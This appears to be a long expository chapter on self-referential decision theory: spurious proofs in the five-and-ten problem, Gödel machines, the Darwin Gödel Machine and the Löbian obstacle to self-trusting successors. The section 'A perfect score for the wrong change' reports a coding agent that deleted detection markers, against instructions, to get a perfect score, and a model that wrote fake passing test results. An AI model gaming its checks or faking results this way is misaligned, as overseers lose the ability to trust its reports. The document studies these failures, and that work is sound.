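Let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". The agent's mistake then follows line by line:

1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. The agent then finds a proof in which x is greater than y, so it takes the five.
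3. U therefore pays 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent does not take the ten, so "A = 10" is false, and "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true because its first part is false.
5. Both halves of P are true. Lines 2 to 4 use only the source code of A and U, so PA proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

(Because the agent's search is limited, a full version of this argument needs Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length.)

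This is a spurious proof, a valid proof that an action has a bad result, which exists only because it stops the agent from taking that action. The axioms it uses are true, and so is P, because the agent does take the five. PA also proves "if A = 10 then U = 10", which is consistent with P. Together, the two sentences imply only that the agent won't take the ten. The agent's mistake is to use "if A = 10 then U = 0" as a prediction of what would happen if it took the ten. A longer search doesn't help, since it only makes the agent more likely to find the spurious proof.

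A reader objects in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* that the example may rely on an agent hard-coded to look for one arbitrary statement. Demski and Garrabrant's agent accepts a range of statements, but they admit that they cheated slightly by having it take the ten by default and the five in response to a proof. If the agent instead accepted any proof about both payoffs, took the better action and checked short proofs first, it would take the ten, because the code of U gives a very short proof that each bill pays its own value.

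But the shortest proof is sometimes spurious. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) describes a world that pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a family of theories to which these agents belong.) The agent gets its proofs from a separate search program, checks them, and acts on any valid proof that some action is best. The search program looks only for a proof that action 1 pays 5 and that anything else pays at most 5. If such a proof exists, the agent takes action 1, which makes the statement true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists.

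Checking every line of the proof does not protect the agent, because every line is correct. The problem can also arise without a malicious search program. If U does a long calculation before paying the 10, the genuine proof has to include that calculation, but the spurious one can skip it and stay about as short as before. A search that favours actions with short proofs might then find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right action.

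### Limiting and ordering the search

One repair is to collect all proofs up to a fixed length before choosing, as the 2010 agent does. In the five-and-ten problem, its list includes the genuine theorem that taking the ten pays 10. A spurious theorem that taking the ten pays 0 does no harm, because the agent picks the action with the highest payoff it has proved. It could prefer the five only if it proved that taking the five pays 10 or more, and if it then took the five, that theorem would be false.

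This assumes that the genuine proof fits within the limit. The follow-up post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), also by cousin_it, calls the limit a "magic constant" that one cannot work out from the code of U alone. Removing the limit does not solve the problem, because the agent must then stop at some proof and may reach a spurious one first.

Another repair, described in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), changes the order of the search. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks whether PA proves that some action leads to it, and it takes the first action for which there is a proof. In the five-and-ten problem, it looks for a way to get 10 before considering any lower payoff, so it never reaches a proof that taking the ten pays 0.

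A spurious proof that taking the five yields 10 could mislead this agent only if PA were inconsistent. If PA proved that the agent won't take the five, it would also prove "if A = 5 then U = 10". If the agent found this theorem first, it would take the five, and PA would then prove both that it does and that it doesn't. If the agent considers the ten first, it takes the ten at once. PA can then prove that the agent doesn't take the five, and the spurious theorem follows, but the agent has already chosen.

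This protection applies only when the agent is evaluating its own choice. Suppose the same procedure must identify the best action for a program that always chooses Low, where the payoffs are 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. PA proves that the program never chooses Medium, so PA also proves "if the program chooses Medium, the payoff is 3". If the procedure considers Medium before High, it then names Medium as the best action. Soares and Fallenstein find this troubling, because a general account of what would happen if a program gave a different output should also work for programs other than the agent itself.

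### Doing what one has proved one won't do

The 2011 post adds a rule called "playing chicken with the universe". The agent works in three steps:

1. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, it takes that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, it finds a payoff u such that PA proves "if A = a then U = u".
3. It takes the action with the highest payoff.

In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves from the code of U that the ten pays 10. If PA also proved that the ten pays 0, it would prove that the agent won't take the ten. Step 1 would then make the agent take it, so PA would have proved a falsehood. If PA proves only truths, it therefore can't prove that the ten pays 0, and the agent takes the ten. The agent also never takes an action because of step 1, although PA cannot prove this.

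To move from step 1 to step 2, the agent has to know that none of the infinitely many proofs shows that it will avoid an action. The post therefore gives it a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. The agent can use it to check whether a search for a particular proof would ever succeed. This removes the arbitrary length limit and makes the order of the search irrelevant, but no computer can implement such an oracle. An ordinary program would again have to limit the length of the proofs it considers.

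Soares and Fallenstein's agent also needs an oracle, because it must know that no proof of a good outcome exists before it moves on to a worse one. They accept this because they aim to define what the best choice is, not to offer a practical algorithm. Even with an oracle, both designs need PA to prove what the best action leads to. Soares and Fallenstein note that PA may be too weak for this when other agents in the environment are searching for proofs about the agent's choice.

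The chicken rule may be hard to avoid. In a 2014 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen studied agents that search for proofs in a simple, known order. He concluded that playing chicken is the only way to guarantee the best behaviour from such agents.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

An agent without proofs can estimate the probability of each possible payoff given each action, and take the action with the highest expected payoff. These conditional probabilities can account for how its choice affects other answers. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions along with the rest of the world. When such an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it treats its own choice as evidence about what the copy will do.

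Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. The copy makes the same choice as the agent, so the agent gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, and it therefore cooperates. An agent that treats the copy's cooperation as having a fixed probability p expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects.

The difficulty is the actions that the agent does not expect to take. The probability of a payoff given an action is

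P(U = u given A = a) = P(U = u and A = a) / P(A = a).

If the agent is certain that it won't take the ten, this ratio is 0/0 for the ten. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own code always has this problem. An agent with limited time may not yet know what it will do, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that it can have the same problem.

If the probability of taking the ten is small but not zero, the formula gives a number, but it may not be sensible. Suppose the agent thinks it has a 0.001 chance of taking the ten. This includes a 0.0009 chance that it takes the ten because a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, and ends up with nothing, and a 0.0001 chance that it takes the ten and gets ten dollars. Its expected payoff given that it takes the ten is then 0.0001 × 10 / 0.001, or one dollar. It therefore takes the five, which makes its low probability for the ten look justified.

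Accurate probabilities do not prevent this. In a comment on the 2010 post, a reader described a world where action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. A probability function assigns 99% to both "if A = 1 then U = 1" and "if A = 2 then U = 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, which makes both statements true. Any score that only compares probabilities with the truth would therefore rate this function highly, although the agent got 995 less than it could have.

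An agent can get evidence about neglected actions through epsilon-exploration, which means sometimes taking them at random. It can do this by taking a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do, a method similar to the chicken rule. The agent must also be unable to predict when it will explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. After enough similar games, it would learn that taking the ten yields 10.

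An agent that explores can still learn the wrong choice when something else in the world predicts its behavior. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent and the copy that the predictor runs each depart from their usual choice 1% of the time, independently. If the usual choice is one box, the $1,000,000 is there 99% of the time, so taking one box pays $990,000 on average and taking both pays $991,000. If the usual choice is both boxes, the averages are $10,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. Either way, the agent learns to take both boxes, so it ends up with about $11,000 a game instead of about $990,000. Using the same random draw for the agent and its copy would correct this, but as cousin_it points out, that amounts to telling the agent where its copies are.

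## Gödel machines: rewriting oneself only after a proof

The agents considered so far choose between actions such as taking a bill or opening a box, without changing their own code. But a program can also treat a change to its code as an action. It then has to compare what it would achieve with the new code and with the old, usually without being able to run both. The Gödel machine, designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility.

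### The parts of the machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer that runs in steps until the end of its life at step T. Its memory at step t is a string of bits s(t), which contains a clock, the latest input from the environment, the current output and the software p. At the start, the software has two parts that share the computing time:

- The problem solver deals with the environment. It can be any existing method, however poor.
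- The proof searcher looks for a proof that some replacement for the current software would do better.

The machine's goal is a utility function u. A typical choice is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life,

u(s, Env) = E_μ[r(time) + … + r(T) | s, Env].

Here Env is the state of the environment, r(τ) is the reward at step τ, and E_μ is the average under a probability distribution μ. The designer may not know μ, but specifies a set of distributions that contains it. Other utility functions are possible, such as the worst-case reward.

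To prove anything about u, the machine needs axioms of six kinds:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory.
- Reward axioms give the value of particular inputs and the cost of computing and acting. For example, the total reward might rise by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
- Environment axioms restrict how inputs can depend on earlier outputs. They can describe the environment completely, or only require it to follow some computable distribution.
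- Uncertainty axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings.
- Initial state axioms list the contents of the memory at step 1, including the software.
- Utility axioms define u.

The software therefore has to contain a description of itself, which is possible using the same trick that let the program Q refer to its own output.

The searcher tries out short programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs, rather than going through proofs directly. A proof technique can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording an observation of the machine's memory, such as "bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555". Observations let the machine learn a program's output by running it, which is sometimes faster than deducing the output from the axioms.

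### The target theorem

A proof technique can also write a candidate program, called switchprog, into a reserved part of the memory. Switchprog may replace all of the machine's software, including the proof searcher. The machine runs it only after proving a target theorem of the form

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)].

The switchbit is a single bit of memory that starts at 0. The symbol ⊕ means setting this bit to the value shown and leaving the rest of memory unchanged. The left side is the expected utility of running switchprog at time t₁. The right side is the expected utility of keeping the old software, which would go on searching for other replacements.

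The time t₁ must be slightly in the future because checking the proof and making the switch take time. When a proof ends with a target theorem, a small routine checks whether enough time remains before t₁. If so, it sets the switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and starts switchprog.

Overwriting the bit seems to avoid the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem. The agent in that problem went wrong because "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true whenever it doesn't take the ten. The target theorem instead compares two complete memory states, and the hardware axioms determine what follows from each, so a proof that the machine won't switch doesn't make switching look bad. But the theorem uses the same environment for both states. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem has already filled the boxes by t₁, switching to a program that takes both boxes will look $1,000 better than keeping one that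 takes a single box.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent and that u can be written in their language. It states that whenever the machine switches because of a target theorem, running switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

The proof is short. Keeping the old software means continuing the search, so the right side of the target theorem includes the value of every replacement the searcher might find later. If waiting for one of them were better, the inequality would be false, and the machine could not prove it.

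Suppose the problem solver earns 1 unit of reward per step and has 1,000 steps left. The searcher has found a rewrite X that earns 1.1 per step but deletes the searcher. If it kept searching, after 100 more steps it would find a rewrite Y that earns 2 per step. Waiting is worth 100 + 900 × 2 = 1,900, while X is worth 1,100, so the target theorem for X is false. A version of X that leaves the searcher running at the same speed would be worth 110 + 1,800 = 1,910, and the machine could accept it. If there were no Y, waiting would be worth 1,000, and even the version that deletes the searcher would be an improvement.

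The left side of the target theorem similarly includes every later rewrite that the new software will make, so a proof shows that the first rewrite is worthwhile with all of those taken into account. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) explains that the machine can't replace its utility function with a bogus one that promises huge rewards, because it would have to prove that the replacement is better according to the present function. The machine would therefore avoid the mistake from the comment thread of adopting a utility function because it gives higher scores.

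The result is "globally optimal" only relative to the utility function, the axioms, the hardware and the initial searcher. Suppose some program would earn 10 per step in the example, but the searcher would need 5,000 steps to prove anything about it. The value of waiting doesn't include that program, so the machine may switch to something much worse. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, by contrast, compares a program with every program the hardware can run. Schmidhuber's theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself.

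Consistent axioms can still be false, for example if they misdescribe the processor. The machine might then prove that a switch raises utility when the switch actually lowers it. The theorem holds for a real machine only if the axioms are true of that machine and its surroundings.

### Why the first rewrite is hard to reach

The target theorem may have a short proof in simple cases. Schmidhuber imagines a machine whose problem solver is AIXItl, which must go through an enormous number of proofs before it takes its first action. If the environment gives a reward for every press of a lever, and the axioms state this, the machine can easily prove that it should stop preparing and start pressing.

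He also suggests that a proof only has to establish which utility is higher, without calculating either. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the short time it takes to make the change.

I think this example is harder than it looks. The machine might easily prove that the new subroutine gives the same results in half the time, but a target theorem is about reward, so it also has to prove that the time saved will earn it more reward. Schmidhuber offers a weaker version of the target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, that requires only a proof that the change does no harm. Even then, the machine has to show that the faster searcher won't approve harmful rewrites. The natural argument is that the searcher will approve a rewrite only after proving it useful, but Löb's theorem makes it difficult for the machine to rely on its own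 future proofs (the Löbian obstacle).

In more realistic environments, a proof also has to cover how a change will affect everything the machine does later and how its surroundings will respond. For example, a small change to a robot's walking program could affect when it runs out of fuel. Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than complete ones. His example is an agent with an empty fridge at 8 pm, half an hour before the shops close. It can prove that it should leave now and work out the details of the route later.

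The machine initially searches for the proof with a form of Levin search. For example, a proof technique of l instructions can get a K^(−l) share of the time, where K is the number of instructions in the language.

With 50 instructions to choose from, a proof technique of only 20 instructions gets about 1 in 10^34 of the search time. If the technique takes a million steps to write its proof, a computer running 10^18 steps a second could need about 10^22 seconds to finish the proof, or more than 20,000 times the age of the universe.

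Schmidhuber argues that such constants are less serious for his machine than for Hutter's algorithm, whose proof searcher never changes. The Gödel machine can replace its searcher with a faster one. It can also reuse successful proof techniques by spending half of each later search on extensions of the most recent one. But neither helps with the first proof, which the original searcher has to find at its original speed.

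Michael Zhang, a PhD student at Toronto, writes in his notes on the design that assuming such a searcher "almost feels like cheating", because he considers the searcher the crucial part and the problem solver little more than a starting point. This is slightly unfair, as Schmidhuber does specify a searcher that anyone could program. But he doesn't show that it would find a useful rewrite within the machine's lifetime.

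### Could people do any better?

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements that it can't prove are improvements. Some have no proof from its axioms, and others have proofs that it can't find in time. He thinks the missing proofs should not worry us, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". He answers the objection that theorem proving is hard by saying that people and Gödel machines face the same fundamental limits.

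This is right if the aim is a guarantee. A person who has no proof that a rewrite is useful can't be certain of it either. But programmers improve software without proofs all the time, for example by timing two versions of a routine on 1,000 typical inputs and keeping the faster one.

Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm worked in much the same way. It let a learning program modify itself, measured the rewards that followed, and undid changes that had not been followed by faster gains. He calls the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, but he reports that programs using the older method had already solved a complex task in which they could observe only part of their environment.

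The machine might also use tests, by recording the 1,000 timings as observations and using its probability axioms to prove that one version has a higher expected utility. This could work when the machine is uncertain about its environment, such as which inputs it will receive.

The standard probability axioms that Schmidhuber gives the machine don't handle logical uncertainty. Suppose the machine is comparing two versions of a program and knows exactly how likely each input is. The average running time of each version is then a fixed number that follows from the axioms, like a digit of π. Trial runs on a sample of inputs can't change that number, so the machine still has to prove which average is lower. A programmer would treat the trials as evidence. To do the same, the machine would need provisional probabilities for statements about its own programs, which the axioms don't supply.

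### Attempts to build one

*A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) took up the task of building the machine, and *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation* followed in 2012. In MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink explained why he thought self-modifying code was worth reconsidering. Programmers once used it to save memory, but mostly gave it up because it caused errors and memory became cheap. He hoped that progress in automated reasoning would let a machine decide for itself when and how to change its code. He was then still working on an implementation, in collaboration with MIRI.

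The project doesn't seem to have produced a machine that improves itself by proof. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), there was no feasible implementation until powerful agents based on language models appeared, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses such agents, relies on tests instead of proofs.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) returns to the original standard of requiring a proof before each rewrite. It describes a self-improvement program for language models and claims that the program is equivalent to a Gödel machine and inherits its optimality guarantee. But the guarantee covers only changes for which the system has a certified proof of the target theorem, and the equivalence does not make such proofs easier to find.

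### Tests in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proven beneficial. For example, even a tool for running tests may not help a program that writes code, because the benefit depends on how the language model behind the program was trained. A tool that helps in one setup may confuse the model in another.

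Their system therefore tries changes out. It works with coding agents, which are Python programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. The first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
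2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes an improvement and adds it to its code to create a new agent.
3. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks, starting with 10 and adding more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

A Gödel machine would never knowingly accept a change that lowers its expected utility. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps weaker agents because testing can't guarantee that the best agent so far is a good one to modify further. In one experiment of 80 iterations, two of the best agent's ancestors, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents.

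It can also rewrite less of itself than a Gödel machine can. The language model stays the same, and the agents cannot change the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

Zhang and colleagues used two sets of programming tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to fix problems in existing Python projects, while Polyglot covers several programming languages and mostly involves writing a solution from scratch. Each run started from a single agent and created 80 more.

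| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, subset of tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used during the run | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench run, tested with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench run, tested with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench run, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot run, tested on SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 24.5% |

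The improvements were mostly practical. Agents learned to view selected lines of a file and replace a piece of text, whereas the first agent could only overwrite the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best one.

The drop from 38.0% to 30.7% on Polyglot shows a weakness of selecting agents by testing. With 50 tasks, chance can easily move a score by 7 percentage points, and the agent that scores best out of many was probably lucky. Even so, the score on all tasks more than doubled.

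The SWE-bench agent kept its advantage when Zhang and colleagues gave it other language models, which suggests that its changes were not just tricks suited to the original model. The evidence that skills carry over from Polyglot to SWE-bench is weaker, since an increase from 20.0% to 24.5% on 200 tasks would be only nine more tasks solved.

Two comparisons show that both the self-improvement and the archive contributed. When the first agent made all the modifications, progress soon slowed. Without an archive, the system always modified the latest working agent, and a single bad change made later improvements harder. One full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

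In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit concluding that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined the 138 problems, out of 500, that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82, or one-sixth of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026 on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

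This matters less for the rise from 20% to 50% than for comparisons between models. The first and last agents used the same language model, so the model's training can't by itself explain the rise. But faulty tests affect which agents the system favours, because the system may count a correct solution as a failure.

### Choosing which agents to build on

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that agents that are better at coding are also better at improving their own code. This is plausible, since improving their own code is a coding task. But an agent can score well on the benchmark and still produce poor modified versions of itself.

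Wang and colleagues introduced the Huxley-Gödel Machine in 2025 to try to measure this directly. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the system guides its search by "clade-level metaproductivity". In biology, a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants, so the measure concerns how productive an agent and its descendants are as a group.

Suppose agent A scores 50% but its offspring score 30% and 35%, while agent B scores 40% and its offspring score 50% and 55%. A system that selects agents by their own scores would build on A, but one that selects them by their descendants' scores would build on B. Selecting by descendants is closer to the original Gödel machine, whose target theorem also covers the effects of all later rewrites. But the Gödel machine has to prove that theorem, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine can only estimate the value of later rewrites.

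In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share their experience, while *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) improves coding agents through what it calls comparative evolution. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that Hyperagents, also from 2026, can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, and that this improved performance in several domains. Gödel Agent, an earlier system, can also edit its own self-modification procedure. Such systems come closer to Schmidhuber's aim of leaving no part of the software fixed, but they drop his requirement that the machine prove a change useful before making it.

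### A perfect score for the wrong change

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model behind its agents. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote as if it had used a tool when it had not. In one case, it wrote out passing results for six tests without running any of them.

To detect this, the agent's code added special markers to the log whenever the model really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model must have imitated a tool call. On each task, an agent could score up to 1 point for avoiding such imitations and another for using tools in every call to the model. Its final score was the average over three tasks.

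Over 150 iterations, one agent scored 1.67 by making real progress on the problem, for example by removing invented tool calls from the model's text. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that added the markers. The check then found nothing, even though the model could still produce fake tool calls.

The instructions prohibited the agents from changing the markers, and the system hid the checking code from them. Zhang and colleagues found that agents cheated more often when they could see that code. A system that selected agents only by score would have chosen the one that disabled the check.

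A proof requirement would not have prevented this if the machine's utility function had been the same score. Deleting the markers raises the score, so a Gödel machine could have proved that the change was useful. Its software can't overwrite the inputs that carry its rewards, but its actions can influence whatever sends them. Schmidhuber describes an environment where the machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible. He writes that the machine may delete most of its slower software there, including the proof searcher.

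## Proving that a successor keeps the goal

An agent that builds a cleverer successor usually can't predict what the successor will do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, points out that its programmers ran the program without knowing its moves. If they had been able to predict every move, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves, and none of them could. But they knew how the program searched through possible continuations, and this gave them good reason to think that it would choose moves that led to a win.

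*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) asks how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. According to MIRI's summary of the paper, an agent has to reason about a smarter successor in abstract terms, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart. This is called the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, the agent must approve the successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, what state it will be in or what it will do. Similarly, as we become more confident that a chess program is strong, we become surer that it will win but less sure of its next move.

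An agent's uncertainty about what its successor will do is mostly logical uncertainty. Deep Blue's programmers had its code, which largely determined its move in any given position, but they couldn't do the calculation by hand. Expected utility theory in its usual form doesn't help, because it compares options by their consequences, and the consequences of building a successor include everything the successor goes on to do.

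### The same outputs or the same goal

Hutter's algorithm M replaces a slow program with a faster one after proving that both give the same output for every input. The proof is complete before the new program runs, and it covers all of the program's output. M therefore doesn't need to rely on any reasoning the new program does later.

But this standard excludes any successor that makes better decisions, because better decisions are different outputs. For example, a chess program that has to reproduce its predecessor's moves can choose them faster but can't choose better ones.

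For some goals, an agent can use a cleverer program without trusting it. If the goal is to find a ZFC proof of a given theorem, the agent can have any program search for one and check the result with its existing proof checker. Most actions can't be handled this way, because they have effects before anyone can check them.

Suppose an agent controls the valves of a water tank, and its goal is to never let the tank overflow. It could hand control to a successor that finds proofs a thousand times faster and might open the valves in combinations the agent has never considered. Watching the tank for a year can't confirm that it will never overflow, so the agent has to decide in advance whether the successor's way of choosing actions is safe.

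### Deriving the Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the general problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A tiling agent approves successors much like itself, so the same design repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose the builder and the successor both have the goal G and use the same theory T, such as Peano arithmetic (PA). Each takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action achieves G. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* states the further assumption that both agents have perfect information and complete control over their surroundings, so that such a proof guarantees success. Here □P means that P has a proof in T.

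Building the successor is itself an action, so the builder needs a proof in T of "if I build the successor, then G". The obvious argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the builder builds the successor. The successor then takes some action c. (Leaving the valves alone counts as an action.)
2. The successor takes c only after finding a proof that c achieves G, so □(the successor takes c → G).
3. Whatever T proves about actions and the goal is true, so if the successor takes c, then G.
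4. The successor takes c, so G.

The builder can verify steps 1 and 2 from the successor's code, and step 4 is ordinary logic. Step 3 needs T to prove

□(the successor takes c → G) → (the successor takes c → G).

By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves "the successor takes c → G". This is the Löbian obstacle.

The builder doesn't know which action the successor will choose, so it needs step 3 for every action c that the successor might take. For each one, it must already be able to prove either that c achieves G or that the successor won't take it. If the successor will make 40 decisions with 30 options each, there are about 10^59 possible sequences of actions, and a builder that could do this for every sequence wouldn't need a cleverer successor.

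The builder would act on the same proof if it had found the proof itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine whose assistant only proves theorems. Both use the same theory, and the machine may act once it has proved a sentence A. When the assistant reports a proof of A, the machine can conclude that A is provable, but not that A is true. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

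The machine can't rely on its own future proofs either. A theory can have a short proof that a sentence is provable even when every proof of the sentence has at least 10^100 symbols. A machine that must prove the sentence itself before acting would have to write out one of those long proofs.

If we add to T an axiom that everything the extended theory proves is true, then by Löb's theorem it proves every sentence, including that any action achieves the goal.

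Complete self-trust can also go wrong in a less obvious way, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox in 2013. Suppose an agent's goal is for a button to be pressed at some point. Each day, the agent can press it or leave the job to the next day's version of itself. If it trusts that version's proofs, it can reason: "Tomorrow's version will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed, so the button will get pressed, and I don't have to press it today." Every later version can reason the same way, and then the button never gets pressed.

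### Successors with weaker theories

A theory can't prove that all its own theorems are true, but a stronger theory can do this for a weaker one. Let T₀ be PA. Let T₁ be T₀ plus every sentence of the form "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". Build T₂ from T₁ and T₃ from T₂ in the same way. A builder that uses T₃ can now complete step 3 for a successor that uses T₂. If the chain continues, it looks like this:

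| Agent | Theory it uses | Theory its successor can use |
|---|---|---|
| First | T₃ | T₂ |
| Second | T₂ | T₁ |
| Third | T₁ | PA |
| Fourth | PA | none as strong as PA |

The fourth agent can keep running the tank on its own proofs, but it can't approve a successor that acts on proofs in PA. It could approve one that uses only part of PA, but that successor would be weaker still.

A self-improving agent would be able to prove a little less after each improvement. For example, T₂ proves that T₁ is consistent, but T₁ can't prove this.

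If the first agent started with T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀₀₀₀, a billion levels above PA, it could approve one rewrite a second for almost 32 years. It could even start with a theory that lets it trust T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on all at once. But its successor would have to use one particular theory from that list, and from there the number of rewrites is finite again.

In 2016, when the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, asked for opinions on three papers from MIRI, a reviewer suggested that a long finite chain might be enough in practice. The reviewer also suggested a modular agent that can improve some of its parts as long as they keep certain fairly weak properties.

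Soares replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it didn't help. He agreed that finite chains help in a sense. But he said that MIRI was treating the obstacle as a symptom of a gap in current models of reasoning, which picking a big number doesn't fill, and that it did not have an arithmetical agent that needed only a big enough number to run.

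### Fallenstein's descending sequence

Benja Fallenstein found a way to make the chain endless, using an infinite sequence of true theories U₀, U₁, U₂, …, each of which contains PA and proves that the next one is consistent.

One can build such a sequence with the help of a ZFC contradiction that presumably doesn't exist. Let PA₀ be PA, and let each PA_(j+1) be PA_j plus the axiom "PA_j is consistent". Let k be the smallest number that encodes a ZFC proof of 0 = 1, if there is one. The theory U_n is PA plus the axiom

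"if k exists, then PA_(k−n) is consistent".

For any particular n, PA can check that none of the numbers up to n encodes such a proof, so k is larger than n if it exists. U_n then proves that U_(n+1) is consistent by considering two cases:

- Suppose k exists. By the axiom of U_n, PA_(k−n) is consistent. One of its own axioms is "PA_(k−n−1) is consistent", and this implies the extra axiom of U_(n+1). Every theorem of U_(n+1) is therefore a theorem of PA_(k−n), so U_(n+1) is consistent.
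- Suppose k doesn't exist, so ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves that every PA_j is consistent, so it proves all the axioms of U_(n+1). U_(n+1) is therefore consistent too.

Consistency is weaker than what step 3 required, but it is enough to show that the tank never overflows. Suppose a successor using U₁ acts on a proof that its action prevents the tank from ever overflowing, and the tank overflows at step 500. A calculation of the first 500 steps then gives a proof in U₁ that the successor took this action and the tank overflowed. U₁ would then be inconsistent, but U₀ proves that it is consistent. A builder using U₀ can therefore prove that the tank will never overflow. The successor can prove the same about its own successor, which uses U₂, and so on forever. Every agent's theory is at least as strong as PA.

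This works because one finite calculation can show that the goal has failed. It doesn't work for a goal such as pressing a button at some point, because if nobody ever presses the button, no calculation at any step can show the failure. A consistent theory can also prove false claims that something exists or will eventually happen. For example, if PA is consistent, then so is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", which implies that there is a proof of a contradiction in PA when there isn't one.

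The sequence is also artificial. Whether ZFC has a contradiction is irrelevant to water tanks, and an agent has no other reason to believe these particular axioms. The construction avoids Löb's theorem because no theory in the sequence can prove that the chain goes on forever. U₀, for example, cannot rule out that it ends at k.

### A horizon with no fixed length

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft also describes a method called parametric polymorphism, which lets every agent use the same theory. The theory, which we can call K, is PA with an extra symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. For every statement φ(κ), it has the axiom

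"if κ > 0 and K proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)".

K can therefore trust its own theorems after lowering κ by one.

To use this for the tank, let an agent act at step t only if K proves that the tank won't overflow at any step from t to t + κ. A builder can approve a successor that follows the same rule at step t + 1:

1. The builder proves from the valve settings that the tank won't overflow at step t.
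2. If κ = 0, there is nothing more to prove.
3. If κ > 0, the successor acts only on a proof in K that the tank won't overflow from step t + 1 to step t + 1 + κ.
4. By the axiom, this claim holds with κ − 1 in place of κ, so the tank won't overflow from step t + 1 to step t + κ.
5. Together with the first step, this covers every step from t to t + κ, which is what the builder's rule requires.

The successor can approve its own successor in exactly the same way, with the same theory and the same rule.

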